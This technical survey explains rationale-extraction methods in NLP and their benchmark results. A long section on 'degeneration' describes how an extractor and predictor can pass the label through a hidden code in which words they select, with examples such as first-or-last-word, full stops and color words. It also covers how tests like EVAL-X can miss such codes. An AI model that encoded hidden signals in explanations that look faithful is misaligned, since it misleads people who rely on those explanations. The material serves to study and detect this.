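The temperature τ controls how close S is to 0 or 1. Suppose the noisy score for selecting a word is 0.9 higher than the score for leaving it out. The program selects the word at any temperature, but the soft value S and its gradient vary a lot with τ.

| Temperature | Soft value S | Change in S per unit change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.206 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |

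At a high temperature, every word gets a small, steady gradient, but the soft value is far from the 1 that the predictor received. At a low temperature, the two values are close, but the gradient estimate is noisy because most words get almost no gradient, while a word whose two noisy scores are nearly equal can get one as large as 2.5. *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore starts at a temperature of 5 and lowers it exponentially to 0.1.

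The approximation makes the gradient biased, meaning it is wrong even on average. For example, suppose a text has a single word and a true rating of 0.6, and the predictor outputs 1 if it sees the word and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is 0.16 with the word and 0.36 without it, so the extractor should select the word.

Now suppose the predictor outputs z for a mask value of z. The error is then (z − 0.6)², and its slope at z = 1 is +0.8, so lowering z slightly would reduce the error. A continuous mask could be lowered to 0.6, where the prediction is perfect, but a binary mask can only keep the whole word or drop it.

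How much this matters depends on the current selection probability. The average gradients for the word's logit at a temperature of 1 are shown below. A negative gradient makes selection more likely.

| Selection probability | True gradient | Straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.033 |
| 0.9 | −0.018 | +0.046 |

The straight-through gradient has the right sign when the probability of selecting the word is 0.5 and the wrong sign when it is 0.9. Training would settle at a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. This does no harm in this case, since the program would still select the word at test time. Drawing more masks reduces the error of a policy gradient estimate. It also makes the straight-through estimate more precise, but doesn't remove its bias.

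In return, the variance is much lower. A single backward pass gives each word its own derivative, including the words the mask left out.

### The information bottleneck

In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues also switched to Gumbel-Softmax because policy gradient gave them unstable results. They kept the temperature at 0.7 and selected whole sentences. Their main contribution is a different way to control length.

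The information bottleneck principle asks for a representation that is informative about the label and otherwise contains as little of the input as possible. For a rationale R, the objective is to minimize

I(X; R) − β · I(R; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance. Neither term is practical to compute, so Paranjape and colleagues derived a bound that training can minimize instead:

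E[−log p(Y | R)] + β · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ π)

In the bound, β weights the second term. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second compares pᵢ, the probability of selecting sentence i, with a fixed prior π, such as 0.2 for a target of 20%. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ π) = p · log(p/π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

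When π = 0.2, a sentence selected with probability 0.2 adds nothing to the penalty. Raising the probability to 1 adds 1.61, and lowering it to 0 adds 0.22. The extractor therefore moves a sentence's probability toward 0 or 1 only if this improves the prediction enough. The small penalty for dropping a sentence also helps keep the extractor from selecting nothing.

An ordinary length penalty has no such term, even in the version that applies only above a limit. Paranjape and colleagues compared the ordinary penalty with the bottleneck on five tasks. For yes-or-no reading questions with a target of 20%, the model selected an average of 4% of the sentences with the ordinary penalty and 22% with the bottleneck. For medical trial results with the same target, it selected 10% and 20%.

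The predictions also improved, but by less. On movie reviews, the F1 score of the predicted labels was 0.840 with the bottleneck and 0.818 with the limited length penalty, while a model given the full text reached 0.910. The bottleneck also scored higher than the penalty on the other tasks, in one case by only 0.004.

The comparison doesn't quite test learning from labels alone, because the researchers chose each method's settings by checking which rationales best matched human marks on held-out data. For the beer reviews, only the test set has such marks, so they chose the settings on the test set. This probably makes the reported overlap with human marks too high for all the methods.

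### Selection without sampling

It is also possible to avoid random masks altogether. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, compute the mask as the solution of a small optimization problem. In simplified form, the program looks for the mask values zᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximize

Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B

Here sᵢ is the extractor's score for word i. Each rᵢ is zero or positive and rewards selecting neighboring words, which serves the same purpose as the 2016 penalty for switches. B is the length limit, which the user sets directly as a share of the text.

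The squared term makes the solution differentiable. For one word with no neighbors and no length limit, the best mask value z is the score clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so raising the score from 0.3 to 0.31 also raises z from 0.3 to 0.31. Without the squared term, the best z would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the score became positive, and a step like that blocks backpropagation.

The solver finds good masks with the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text word by word and keeps the best partial selection for each number of words used so far. The number of steps grows with the length of the text times the word limit. For a 145-word review and a limit of 10%, one pass takes only about 2,000 steps.

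Guerreiro and Martins compared this method with several others over five random seeds. For the policy gradient and Gumbel-Softmax models, the next table shows versions that select the highest-scoring words at test time, up to a fixed length. The first two columns give the F1 score of the predicted labels, and the last two give the F1 overlap with human marks. Ranges across seeds are in parentheses.

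| Method | SST, labels | Hotels, labels | Beer, overlap | Hotels, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| Policy gradient with baseline | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) | 0.14 (0.13–0.18) |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
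| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

SPECTRA is the most stable method, and HardKuma predicts about equally well. On beer reviews, HardKuma's best run matched the text that people had marked far better than any SPECTRA run did, but other HardKuma runs selected no text. Someone who can train HardKuma several times and has a few marked reviews for choosing the best run might still prefer it.

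Although Gumbel-Softmax is now common, it predicted the labels worse than plain policy gradient on every dataset except hotel reviews, one of five. Its rationales matched the human marks better. Policy gradient with a baseline, a moving average of earlier costs, did about as well on SST as it did without one, and worse on hotel reviews.

The overlap columns favor SPECTRA somewhat, because the human marks cover whole sentences and SPECTRA rewards selecting neighboring words. When the policy gradient model had to select one unbroken span from each beer review, its overlap rose from 0.19 to 0.35, still well below SPECTRA's 0.61.

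### Cutting out the snippets before training the predictor

The differentiable methods still train the extractor and the predictor together, so the predictor can still adapt to poor early selections. Jain and colleagues removed this dependence with a method called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). It works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, which they call the support model, on the full texts.
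2. Use this classifier to score the importance of every word, and cut out the words with the highest scores or the unbroken span with the highest total.
3. Train a new predictor from scratch on these snippets alone.

The scores can come from any method. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention weights. For the attention weights, they took the attention from BERT's classification token to each word and averaged it over the heads of the second-to-last layer. These weights don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because FRESH uses them only to choose the snippets, and the new predictor receives only those snippets.

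The user sets the snippet's length directly, so there are no penalty weights to tune. The 2016 method needed a new search over its weights for each length.

The next table shows macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) and its range over random seeds. Both methods had to select one unbroken span, and FRESH used attention scores to do this. SST has two classes here, AGNews has news articles on four topics, and the Evidence Inference task is to tell from a medical abstract whether a treatment had an effect.

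| Task | Share of text | Full text | 2016 method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.71 (0.49–0.83) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.83 (0.80–0.92) | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) |

FRESH did much better on three of the tasks. On AGNews the methods performed about the same, and when they could select scattered words, the 2016 method scored slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.91. News topics are probably easy for any extractor, since almost any handful of content words from a sports report will show that it is about sports.

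On SST, the best run of the 2016 method scored slightly higher than the best run of FRESH. So the 2016 method could find good selections, but it often failed to, while FRESH got nearly the same result in every run.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Jain and colleagues rebuilt all the models on BERT or close relatives of it and cut every rationale to the same fixed length at test time. FRESH trains its predictor on snippets of exactly that length. The 2016 method trains its predictor on sampled masks of varying length, so its predictor may not have learned to handle the shortened rationales.

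The effect seems to be especially large for HardKuma, which scored only 0.60 on SST in these experiments and fell to 0.18 in its worst run on AGNews. Guerreiro and Martins got 0.80 on SST after careful tuning, and they found it critical to use HardKuma's own rule for selecting words at test time instead of a fixed length. They also got steadier results from the 2016 method, whose worst run on SST with scattered words scored 0.71, compared with 0.47 for Jain and colleagues. The method's average there was much the same in both studies, though, so FRESH's advantage on this task is unlikely to come only from a poor reimplementation.

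In FRESH, the final predictor can't correct the extractor, so if the support model gives high scores to words that are of little use by themselves, the snippets stay poor. The choice of scores matters a good deal. On SST, gradient scores gave an F1 of 0.70, no better than the 2016 method. On reading questions, they gave 0.67, while attention gave 0.63.

### Learning from a larger extractor

*Learn from A Rationalist* introduces REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), which first trains a large extractor and predictor jointly in the usual way. This pair is the teacher for a smaller pair, the student, which learns from the labels and from the teacher's selections and predictions.

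The student's own loss combines the cross-entropy of its predictions with a penalty for missing the target length:

L_own = cross-entropy + λ · (Σ Mᵢ − n · p)²

Here n is the number of words and p the target selection rate. The teacher adds a second loss:

L_teacher = 0.5 · Σ KL(Tᵢ ‖ Sᵢ) + τ² · KL(ŷ_T ‖ ŷ_S)

Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the soft selection values of the teacher and the student for word i, and ŷ_T and ŷ_S are their predicted label probabilities, softened by the same temperature τ. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that softened predictions produce at high temperatures. The total loss is

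L = 0.3 · L_own + 0.7 · L_teacher

As the temperature falls from 5 to 0.1, the student learns less about how strongly the teacher favors selecting each word. Suppose the teacher scores selecting a word above leaving it out by 2 points for one word and by 1 point for another. Ignoring the noise, the soft values at a temperature of 5 are 0.60 and 0.55, so the student learns a mild preference for the first word. At 0.1 both values are practically 1, so the student learns only to select both.

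The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds. CIFAR-100 is another image task, here with 20 broad classes.

| Task | Student | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, about 10% selected | BERT Small | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Movie reviews, about 10% selected | BERT Mini | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, about 15% selected | ViT Small | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 15% selected | ViT Tiny | 79.7% | 93.6% |
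| CIFAR-100, about 15% selected | ViT Small | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, about 15% selected | ViT Tiny | 64.5% | 77.7% |

On movie reviews, both students beat networks of their own size that read the full review but had no teacher. The experiments don't show whether a full-text student would also improve with a teacher, so this result isn't evidence that reading less text helps.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 show that most of the gain from teaching comes from the teacher's selections. With only the selections, the two students reached 96.7% and 93.0% accuracy, almost as high as with both selections and predictions. With only the predictions, they fell to 70.2% and 65%, well below their accuracy without a teacher. When each student learned from an earlier extractor of its own size, accuracy rose only to 91.1% and 82%, so the larger gain requires a teacher that is a better extractor.

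The accuracy of the untaught models at different selection rates, again on CIFAR-10, points the same way.

| Target selection rate | ViT Base | ViT Small | ViT Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5% | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| 15% | 96.4% | 88.9% | 79.7% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 87.9% |
| 45% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 93.5% |
| 75% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Whole image | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.8% |

The large network loses little accuracy until the selection rate falls below 15%. The smallest network needs 45% of the image to reach 93.5% accuracy, about the same as it reaches using 15% with a teacher. The curve for text may look different, since selecting only 10% of a movie review reduced accuracy only slightly.

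REKD still requires joint training to produce the teacher. On both image tasks, the researchers used a teacher run with above-average accuracy. They measured only accuracy, arguing that human marks are a poor standard for what a model has learned from its data. The results therefore don't show whether the students select text that a person would recognize as evidence.

### What policy gradient still offers

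Policy gradient gives an unbiased gradient estimate for strictly binary masks. HardKuma's gradient estimate is also unbiased, but for an objective that allows fractional masks. In the single-word example with a true rating of 0.6, policy gradient would on average keep raising the selection probability, while the straight-through gradient would stop raising it between 0.6 and 0.7.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in each training step, and a small bias often harms training less than a lot of noise does. In the comparison by Guerreiro and Martins, policy gradient was competitive on SST but far behind HardKuma and SPECTRA on hotel reviews.

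Policy gradient's other advantage is that it needs only the value of the reward. HardKuma, Gumbel-Softmax and SPECTRA must all compute how the loss would respond to a slight change in a mask value, so they require access to the predictor's internals and a predictor that accepts words at partial strength. With policy gradient, the program can delete the unselected words and pass on a shorter text, as the 2016 method does. The predictor could even be a commercial model that returns only a label.

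FRESH can also delete words, but its extractor doesn't learn from the result. For an ordinary classifier whose gradients are available, there is now little reason to start with policy gradient. It remains useful when the reward can be measured but not differentiated. If people rated how convincing each snippet is, for example, a differentiable method would first need a network that predicts their ratings, while policy gradient could use the ratings directly.

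## Can the extractor and the predictor agree on a secret code?

The extractor and the predictor can agree on a code because the extractor reads the whole text. It can work out the label and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words, whatever those words mean. This problem is called degeneration, and the 2016 training objective does not rule it out. Later methods discourage it by adding an adversary or by training the predictor on random selections. These methods help in experiments, but the proofs behind them rest on assumptions that are hard to check for real text.

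### First word or last word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates the problem with a toy example. Suppose the full text always determines which of two classes is correct. The extractor selects only the first word if the text belongs to class 0, and only the last word if it belongs to class 1. A predictor that can see the position of the selected word then gets every label right. This one-word rationale is sufficient and compact, but it doesn't explain the label, because the word itself may be irrelevant to the class, such as "poured" at the start of a beer review.

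The code even incurs a smaller penalty than real evidence. With the 2016 penalty weights, the ruby phrase incurs a penalty of 10λ₁, while the first word alone incurs 3λ₁ (one word and one switch). If both lead to the same prediction, policy gradient favors the code.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this holds quite generally. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input positions as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected positions. The best solution for a jointly trained extractor and predictor then selects at most one position per input, because the choice of position can encode the class. They extend the argument to uncertain labels, where different masks stand for different probabilities. A 145-word review has 146 masks that select at most one word, enough to encode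 a probability in steps of less than one percentage point.

The proof assumes that a blank marker replaces each unselected input, so the predictor still receives the position of the selected one. The 2016 method deletes the unselected words instead, which hides the position. The extractor can still encode the label in which words it selects, for example a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones.

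Joint training can find such codes in practice. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an extraction method that uses a differentiable approximation of the selection, on images of handwritten digits. It selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly. The value of one pixel can't show which of ten digits someone wrote, so the predictor must have relied on which pixel was selected.

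### Color words in beer reviews

The evidence for text is less clear. Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 method on passages about the beer's appearance and penalized rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The extractor tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The predictor reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text.

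Most descriptions of a beer's look begin with its color, so a color word is nearly always available. Yu and colleagues suspect that the extractor divided the colors into two groups, one for each label. They attribute the low accuracy to a code that fitted the training reviews but didn't work on new ones.

This is plausible, but the color words may instead have been weak evidence that the extractor selected under a tight limit, since a "washed out yellow" beer does look worse than most. The labels were also unbalanced, so some of the 76.4% may come from guessing the more common label. Yu and colleagues call the color words only a clue. Still, better words were available. Their method, described next, selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from one of the same reviews and reached 80.4%.

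### A third network that reads the complement

If the rationale is only a code, the real evidence is still in the complement. Yu and colleagues therefore add a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the extractor left out. The two predictors have ordinary cross-entropy losses:

Lₚ = E[−log p̂(Y | R)]

L꜀ = E[−log p̂ᶜ(Y | Rᶜ)]

Each predictor minimizes its own loss. The extractor minimizes

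Lₚ + λ · max(0, Lₚ − L꜀ + h) + penalties for length and switches

The middle term is zero only if the complement predictor's loss is higher than the ordinary predictor's by at least the margin h.

In the toy example with equally common classes and h = 0.5, the first-or-last-word code makes Lₚ 0, and L꜀ is also 0 because the complement contains nearly the whole text. The middle term is then 0.5λ. If the extractor selects all the real evidence instead, Lₚ is still 0, but the complement predictor can do no better than chance, so L꜀ is 0.693 and the middle term is 0. The code therefore has the higher total loss if λ is large enough for 0.5λ to exceed the added penalty for a longer rationale.

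Yu and colleagues replace the two losses in the policy gradient reward with the predictors' accuracies, so that the reward stays within a fixed range.

They also prove that a rationale minimizes the extractor's loss if it satisfies sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness. The proof shows that each term of the loss is then at its minimum. A predictor flexible enough to learn the true probabilities has the loss H(Y | R), which is never below H(Y | X) and equals it when the rationale is sufficient. The margin term is zero when the rationale is comprehensive, and the penalties are zero when it is compact.

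The theorem is about the global minimum with ideal predictors. It doesn't show that training reaches that minimum, and interlocking is one reason why it may not. The theorem also assumes that a rationale with all three properties exists. Such a rationale may not exist if a review praises the beer's look in five places and the length limit leaves room for only two.

A more basic gap is that the three conditions allow the extractor to send a code alongside real evidence. Suppose it always selects the right phrase and, in positive reviews only, adds the next full stop. The complement holds little information, and one extra character fits within the limit. This selection meets all three conditions, yet the predictor may be using only the full stop, in which case the convincing phrase shown to a reader had no influence on the prediction.

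### Telling the extractor the label

Yu and colleagues also changed the extractor. They argued that an extractor may pick misleading evidence if it isn't given the label that its rationale should support. In their "introspective" design, a classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the extractor receives this prediction along with the text. The extractor never receives the true label, so the design also works on new reviews.

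A label-aware extractor makes degeneration more likely, because it can encode the label without first inferring it from the text. The next table gives results on full beer reviews with labels for look. A classifier given the whole review was right 87.6% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
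| 2016 method | 82.1% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| 2016 method with adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Label-aware | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.5% | 59.6% |
| Label-aware with adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 79.4% |

Without the adversary, the label-aware extractor gave the most accurate predictions but the worst rationales, so accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between these models. Adding the adversary brought rationale precision back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

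Adding the adversary to the ordinary extractor hardly changed precision but raised recall by five points. This suggests that the 2016 method wasn't degenerating much on full reviews, but was selecting too little of the evidence.

The label-aware extractor with the adversary has about the same precision as the 2016 method but predicts the label four points better. The extractor may have selected more informative words from the same sentences, or it may still have passed part of the label to the predictor through a code.

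A predictor's accuracy given only the complement is more informative. Yu and colleagues measured it on passages about a beer's appearance, with rationales of about eight words, and on SemEval 2010 Task 8, where the classifier chooses among 19 relations between two entities in a sentence.

| Method | Look, rationale | Look, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
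| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| 2016 method | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| 2016 method with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Label-aware with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

For the look aspect, the label-aware extractor's rationale predicted the label as well as the full passage did (87.1%). Yet removing that rationale hurt prediction from the remaining text less than removing random words did. Words that are so easy to do without can't contain that much evidence about the label, so this is the study's clearest sign of a code.

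With the adversary, the complement still predicted the look label correctly 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a predictor that sees no words. Much of the evidence therefore stayed outside the rationale, perhaps because eight words could not hold it all.

Yu and colleagues also gave two people passages in which asterisks covered the rationale. The two guessed the label from the remaining words and then said whether those words were enough to judge by. They found the words insufficient in 54.0% of cases when the label-aware extractor with the adversary had chosen the rationale, compared with 43.5% for the 2016 method. Their guesses were right 58.0% of the time with the new method and 63.5% with the 2016 method, where 50% would mean that no evidence was left. So the new method moved more of the evidence into the rationale. The test can't show whether the predictor used that evidence,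 because the two people saw only the words outside the rationale.

### Evidence for each class

In the same year, largely the same group tried a different adversary, which selects words itself, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to extract the evidence for each possible label separately, much as a person lists pros and cons.

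For the label "positive", their method trains three networks:

- A factual extractor selects words from positive reviews.
- A counterfactual extractor selects words from negative reviews.
- A discriminator receives a snippet and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review.

Both extractors are trained to maximize the discriminator's estimate, while the discriminator is trained to tell their snippets apart. Another group like this handles the label "negative".

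A code is a poor strategy in this game because the counterfactual extractor can copy it. Suppose the factual extractor marks positive reviews by selecting a full stop. The counterfactual extractor then selects full stops in negative reviews too, and the discriminator does no better than chance. Now suppose there are equally many positive and negative reviews, and "gorgeous" appears in 30% of the positive ones and 5% of the negative ones. If both extractors select the word wherever it appears, a snippet containing it has a 0.30/0.35, or 86%, chance of coming from a positive review. The counterfactual extractor can't select "gorgeous" more often because most negative reviews don't contain it.

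In general, let pᵢ be the share of positive reviews from which the factual extractor selects word i, and Qᵢ the share of negative reviews that contain this word. The counterfactual extractor's best response is to select the word from a share

qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

of the negative reviews. The factual extractor gains only from words with pᵢ above Qᵢ, so it should select words that are more common in positive reviews. Chang and colleagues conclude that their method won't degenerate.

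The proof depends on strong simplifications. It treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of each other once the label is known. It also assumes that the extractors select each word independently and that the discriminator and the counterfactual extractor play optimally. Phrases like "not gorgeous" violate the first assumption. Hiding the "not" turns criticism into praise, and Chang and colleagues warned the people who judged their snippets about this trick.

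A comparison of the method with the 2016 design used beer reviews and a selection rate of 10% to 12%. In a test with 100 reviews per aspect, people saw only the selected snippets and guessed the sentiment and the aspect.

| Measure | Method | Look | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2016 method | 72.0% | 70.5% | 53.1% |
| Precision | Class-wise | 76.2% | 50.3% | 56.6% |
| People guess the sentiment | 2016 method | 72% | 72% | 61% |
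| People guess the sentiment | Class-wise | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| People guess the aspect | 2016 method | 72% | 70% | 80% |
| People guess the aspect | Class-wise | 72% | 48% | 75% |

People recognized the sentiment more often with class-wise snippets for all three aspects. They recognized the aspect no more often for any of them, and much less often for aroma. Chang and colleagues explain that the annotated aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, while their extractor selects only one of these and then takes suitable words from other parts of the review to reach the required length.

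This pattern fits the game's rewards. The adversary can copy a full stop, but it has more trouble copying praise for the taste, because such praise is rarer in reviews with a low aroma rating. The method therefore discourages arbitrary codes but not shortcuts that correlate with the label. For example, the paper shows that the extractor selected "really light body like water" as evidence against a beer's look, although the phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth.

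The attacker that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 is a close relative of the counterfactual extractor.

### Training the predictor on random masks

A predictor can only use a code that it has learned. Jethani and colleagues therefore keep the extractor's selections out of the predictor's training. Their method, REAL-X, keeps each part of the input with a probability of 0.5, regardless of its content, and trains the predictor to

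maximize E[log q(Y | x masked by r)], with each rᵢ drawn at random

Since the random mask r is independent of the label, there is no code to learn. In the ideal case, the predictor learns the true probability of the label given any subset of the input. The extractor then learns to select a small subset for which this predictor gives the correct label a high probability.

This also avoids the circular training that causes interlocking, because the predictor no longer depends on the extractor. The extractor still learns by a form of policy gradient, and uses a differentiable approximation of the selection only to reduce the variance of its gradient estimates.

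The same idea provides a test for other methods. The test runs EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, on the extractor's selections. If the original predictor does well on these selections and EVAL-X does badly, the original predictor was probably using a code. An ordinary predictor retrained on the selections would not reveal this, because it would learn the code too.

The next table shows the results for handwritten digits. INVASE is a joint method trained by policy gradient with a baseline. BASE-X is a joint version of REAL-X that differs only in how the predictor learns.

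| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, L2X's 11.4% is close to chance. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful because it isolates the effect of random masks.

Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. On these X-rays, the three joint methods were about 75% accurate with their own predictors but 52% to 54% accurate under EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%.

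These experiments used images and artificial data, and the method may need changes for text. If a random mask keeps each word of a 145-word review with probability 0.5, it keeps about 72 words and almost never as few as 14, the length of a typical 10% rationale. The predictor would have to predict from short snippets after training only on much longer ones, so a low score could reflect unfamiliar input rather than a code. Varying the share of words the masks keep should reduce this problem.

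### A formal definition of encoding

EVAL-X catches the crude codes, but some selections combine a code with real evidence. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both. A rationale encodes if the fact that the extractor chose these positions says something about the label that the words at those positions don't. For a set of positions v with the words a, this means

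P(Y | words at v are a, extractor chose v) ≠ P(Y | words at v are a)

An extractor that always selects the same positions can't encode the label in its selection, because the selection never varies. But if it selects a full stop only from positive reviews, it is encoding the label, because reviews with a full stop in that position are no more positive than others.

The definition also covers words that look like good evidence. Puli and colleagues imagine reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An extractor could recognize from "not great" that the review is negative, then select "terrible" because it signals a negative review more strongly. The prediction would be right and the snippet would look convincing, but "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

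Another example shows a limit of the complement test. Let a, b and c be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with 90% probability if c is 1, and equals b with 90% probability if c is 0. The extractor reads c and selects only the coin that matters, a or b.

A predictor that sees which coin the extractor selected is right 90% of the time, as often as one that sees all three, so the rationale is sufficient. It is also comprehensive, because the remaining two coins give no information about the label, and the gap between the two entropies is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The rationale is as short as possible too, so with a suitable margin it meets all of Yu and colleagues' conditions, yet it still encodes. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label a 70% probability of being 1, the average of 90% and 50%. The extractor's choice adds the other 20 percentage points by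 revealing c.

Something similar could happen with a review that compares two beers and identifies the rated one only at the end. The extractor could select praise for the rated beer and leave out the sentence that identifies it. The praise is real evidence, but the reader can't see why it counts when the comments on the other beer don't. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example in which a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. They prove that under a length penalty, joint training favors selections that omit inputs like the blood test.

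Puli and colleagues then ask which tests can detect encoding. They call a test a weak detector if its best possible score always goes to a rationale that doesn't encode. A strong detector ranks every rationale that doesn't encode above every one that does. Tests that train a new predictor on the complement aren't even weak detectors, because they give the coin rationale a perfect score. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, as its losses for the coin example show (lower is better).

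| Selection | Coins selected | Encodes | Loss under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1 | No | 0.693 |
| Always a | 1 | No | 0.611 |
| a or b, depending on c | 1 | Yes | 0.441 |
| c, and a or b depending on c | 2 | No | 0.325 |

Without a length limit, a selection that includes c and carries no hidden code scores best, but if the extractor may select only one coin, the encoding selection scores best. This difference matters because rationale extraction always has a length limit.

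*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the weakness on movie reviews. One of its methods encodes a classifier's predicted label in the selection, using a ratio of each word's likelihoods under the different labels. The method uses nothing else from the classifier, so the selection can't show how the classifier reached its decision. At lengths from 10 to 100 words or word pieces, the method's EVAL-X scores stayed above the cutoff for detecting a code. Words typical of a label do predict it, so EVAL-X doesn't reject them.

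To detect such cases, Puli and colleagues measure the dependence in their definition directly. Their measure is the mutual information between the label and the extractor's choice, given the words at the selected positions:

E[I(extractor chose v; Y | words at v are a)]

The measure is zero exactly when the rationale doesn't encode. In the coin example it is 0.102, the difference between the uncertainty that remains when only a is known (0.611) and the average uncertainty when c is known too (0.509). STRIPE-X, a test built on this measure, is a strong detector according to the paper's proof, and it detected encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for movie reviews. The measure is hard to estimate for long texts because a particular set of ten words in particular positions rarely occurs in more than one review. The probabilities therefore have to come from another trained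 model, whose errors affect the result.

### A guarantee from an adversarial extractor

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, derive a guarantee from two error rates measurable on test data. They name their networks after characters in a type of interactive proof. Merlin is the extractor, Arthur is the predictor, and Morgana is an adversarial extractor that selects parts of the same input to make Arthur give the wrong label. Arthur receives each selection without any indication of which extractor made it, and can answer "Don't know!"

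Their illustration uses pictures of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea to signal a boat and the sky to signal an island. But Morgana could then select the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would take it for an island. Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know!" when shown either sea or sky, which makes the code useless, so Merlin has to select the boat itself.

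Completeness is the rate at which Arthur gives the right label from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the rate at which Morgana fails to make Arthur give the wrong label. Let ε꜀ and εₛ be the corresponding error rates, each for the worse of the two classes. The guarantee concerns the quantity Q, the average probability that another input with the same selected content has the same label. Content that is unrelated to the label has a Q of 0.5 if the classes are equally common. The theorem says

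Q ≥ 1 − ε꜀ − kεₛ / (1 − ε꜀ + kεₛ/B)

where B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one and k = κ/α combines two properties, explained below, that can weaken the guarantee. If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally common and k = 1, then Q is at least 0.90. With k = 10 the guarantee drops to 0.61, and with k = 100 to 0.11, which is worse than useless.

The number α compares the skill of the adversary, Morgana, with that of the extractor, Merlin. It is Morgana's success rate on inputs of the wrong class that contain something Merlin uses, relative to Merlin's success rate on the right class. A weak adversary makes α small, because Morgana may fail to find a code and so leave it in place. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably large if Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin.

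κ measures asymmetric feature correlation, a property of some datasets. In an example with six different fish and six different fruits, class A consists of six pictures with one fish each and a seventh with all the fruits. Class B consists of six pictures with one fruit each and a seventh with all the fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the label. But if Merlin signals class A with a fish and class B with a fruit, Arthur is right for six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool him only on the seventh. Here κ is 6 and Q is only 0.5, although both error rates are 1/7.

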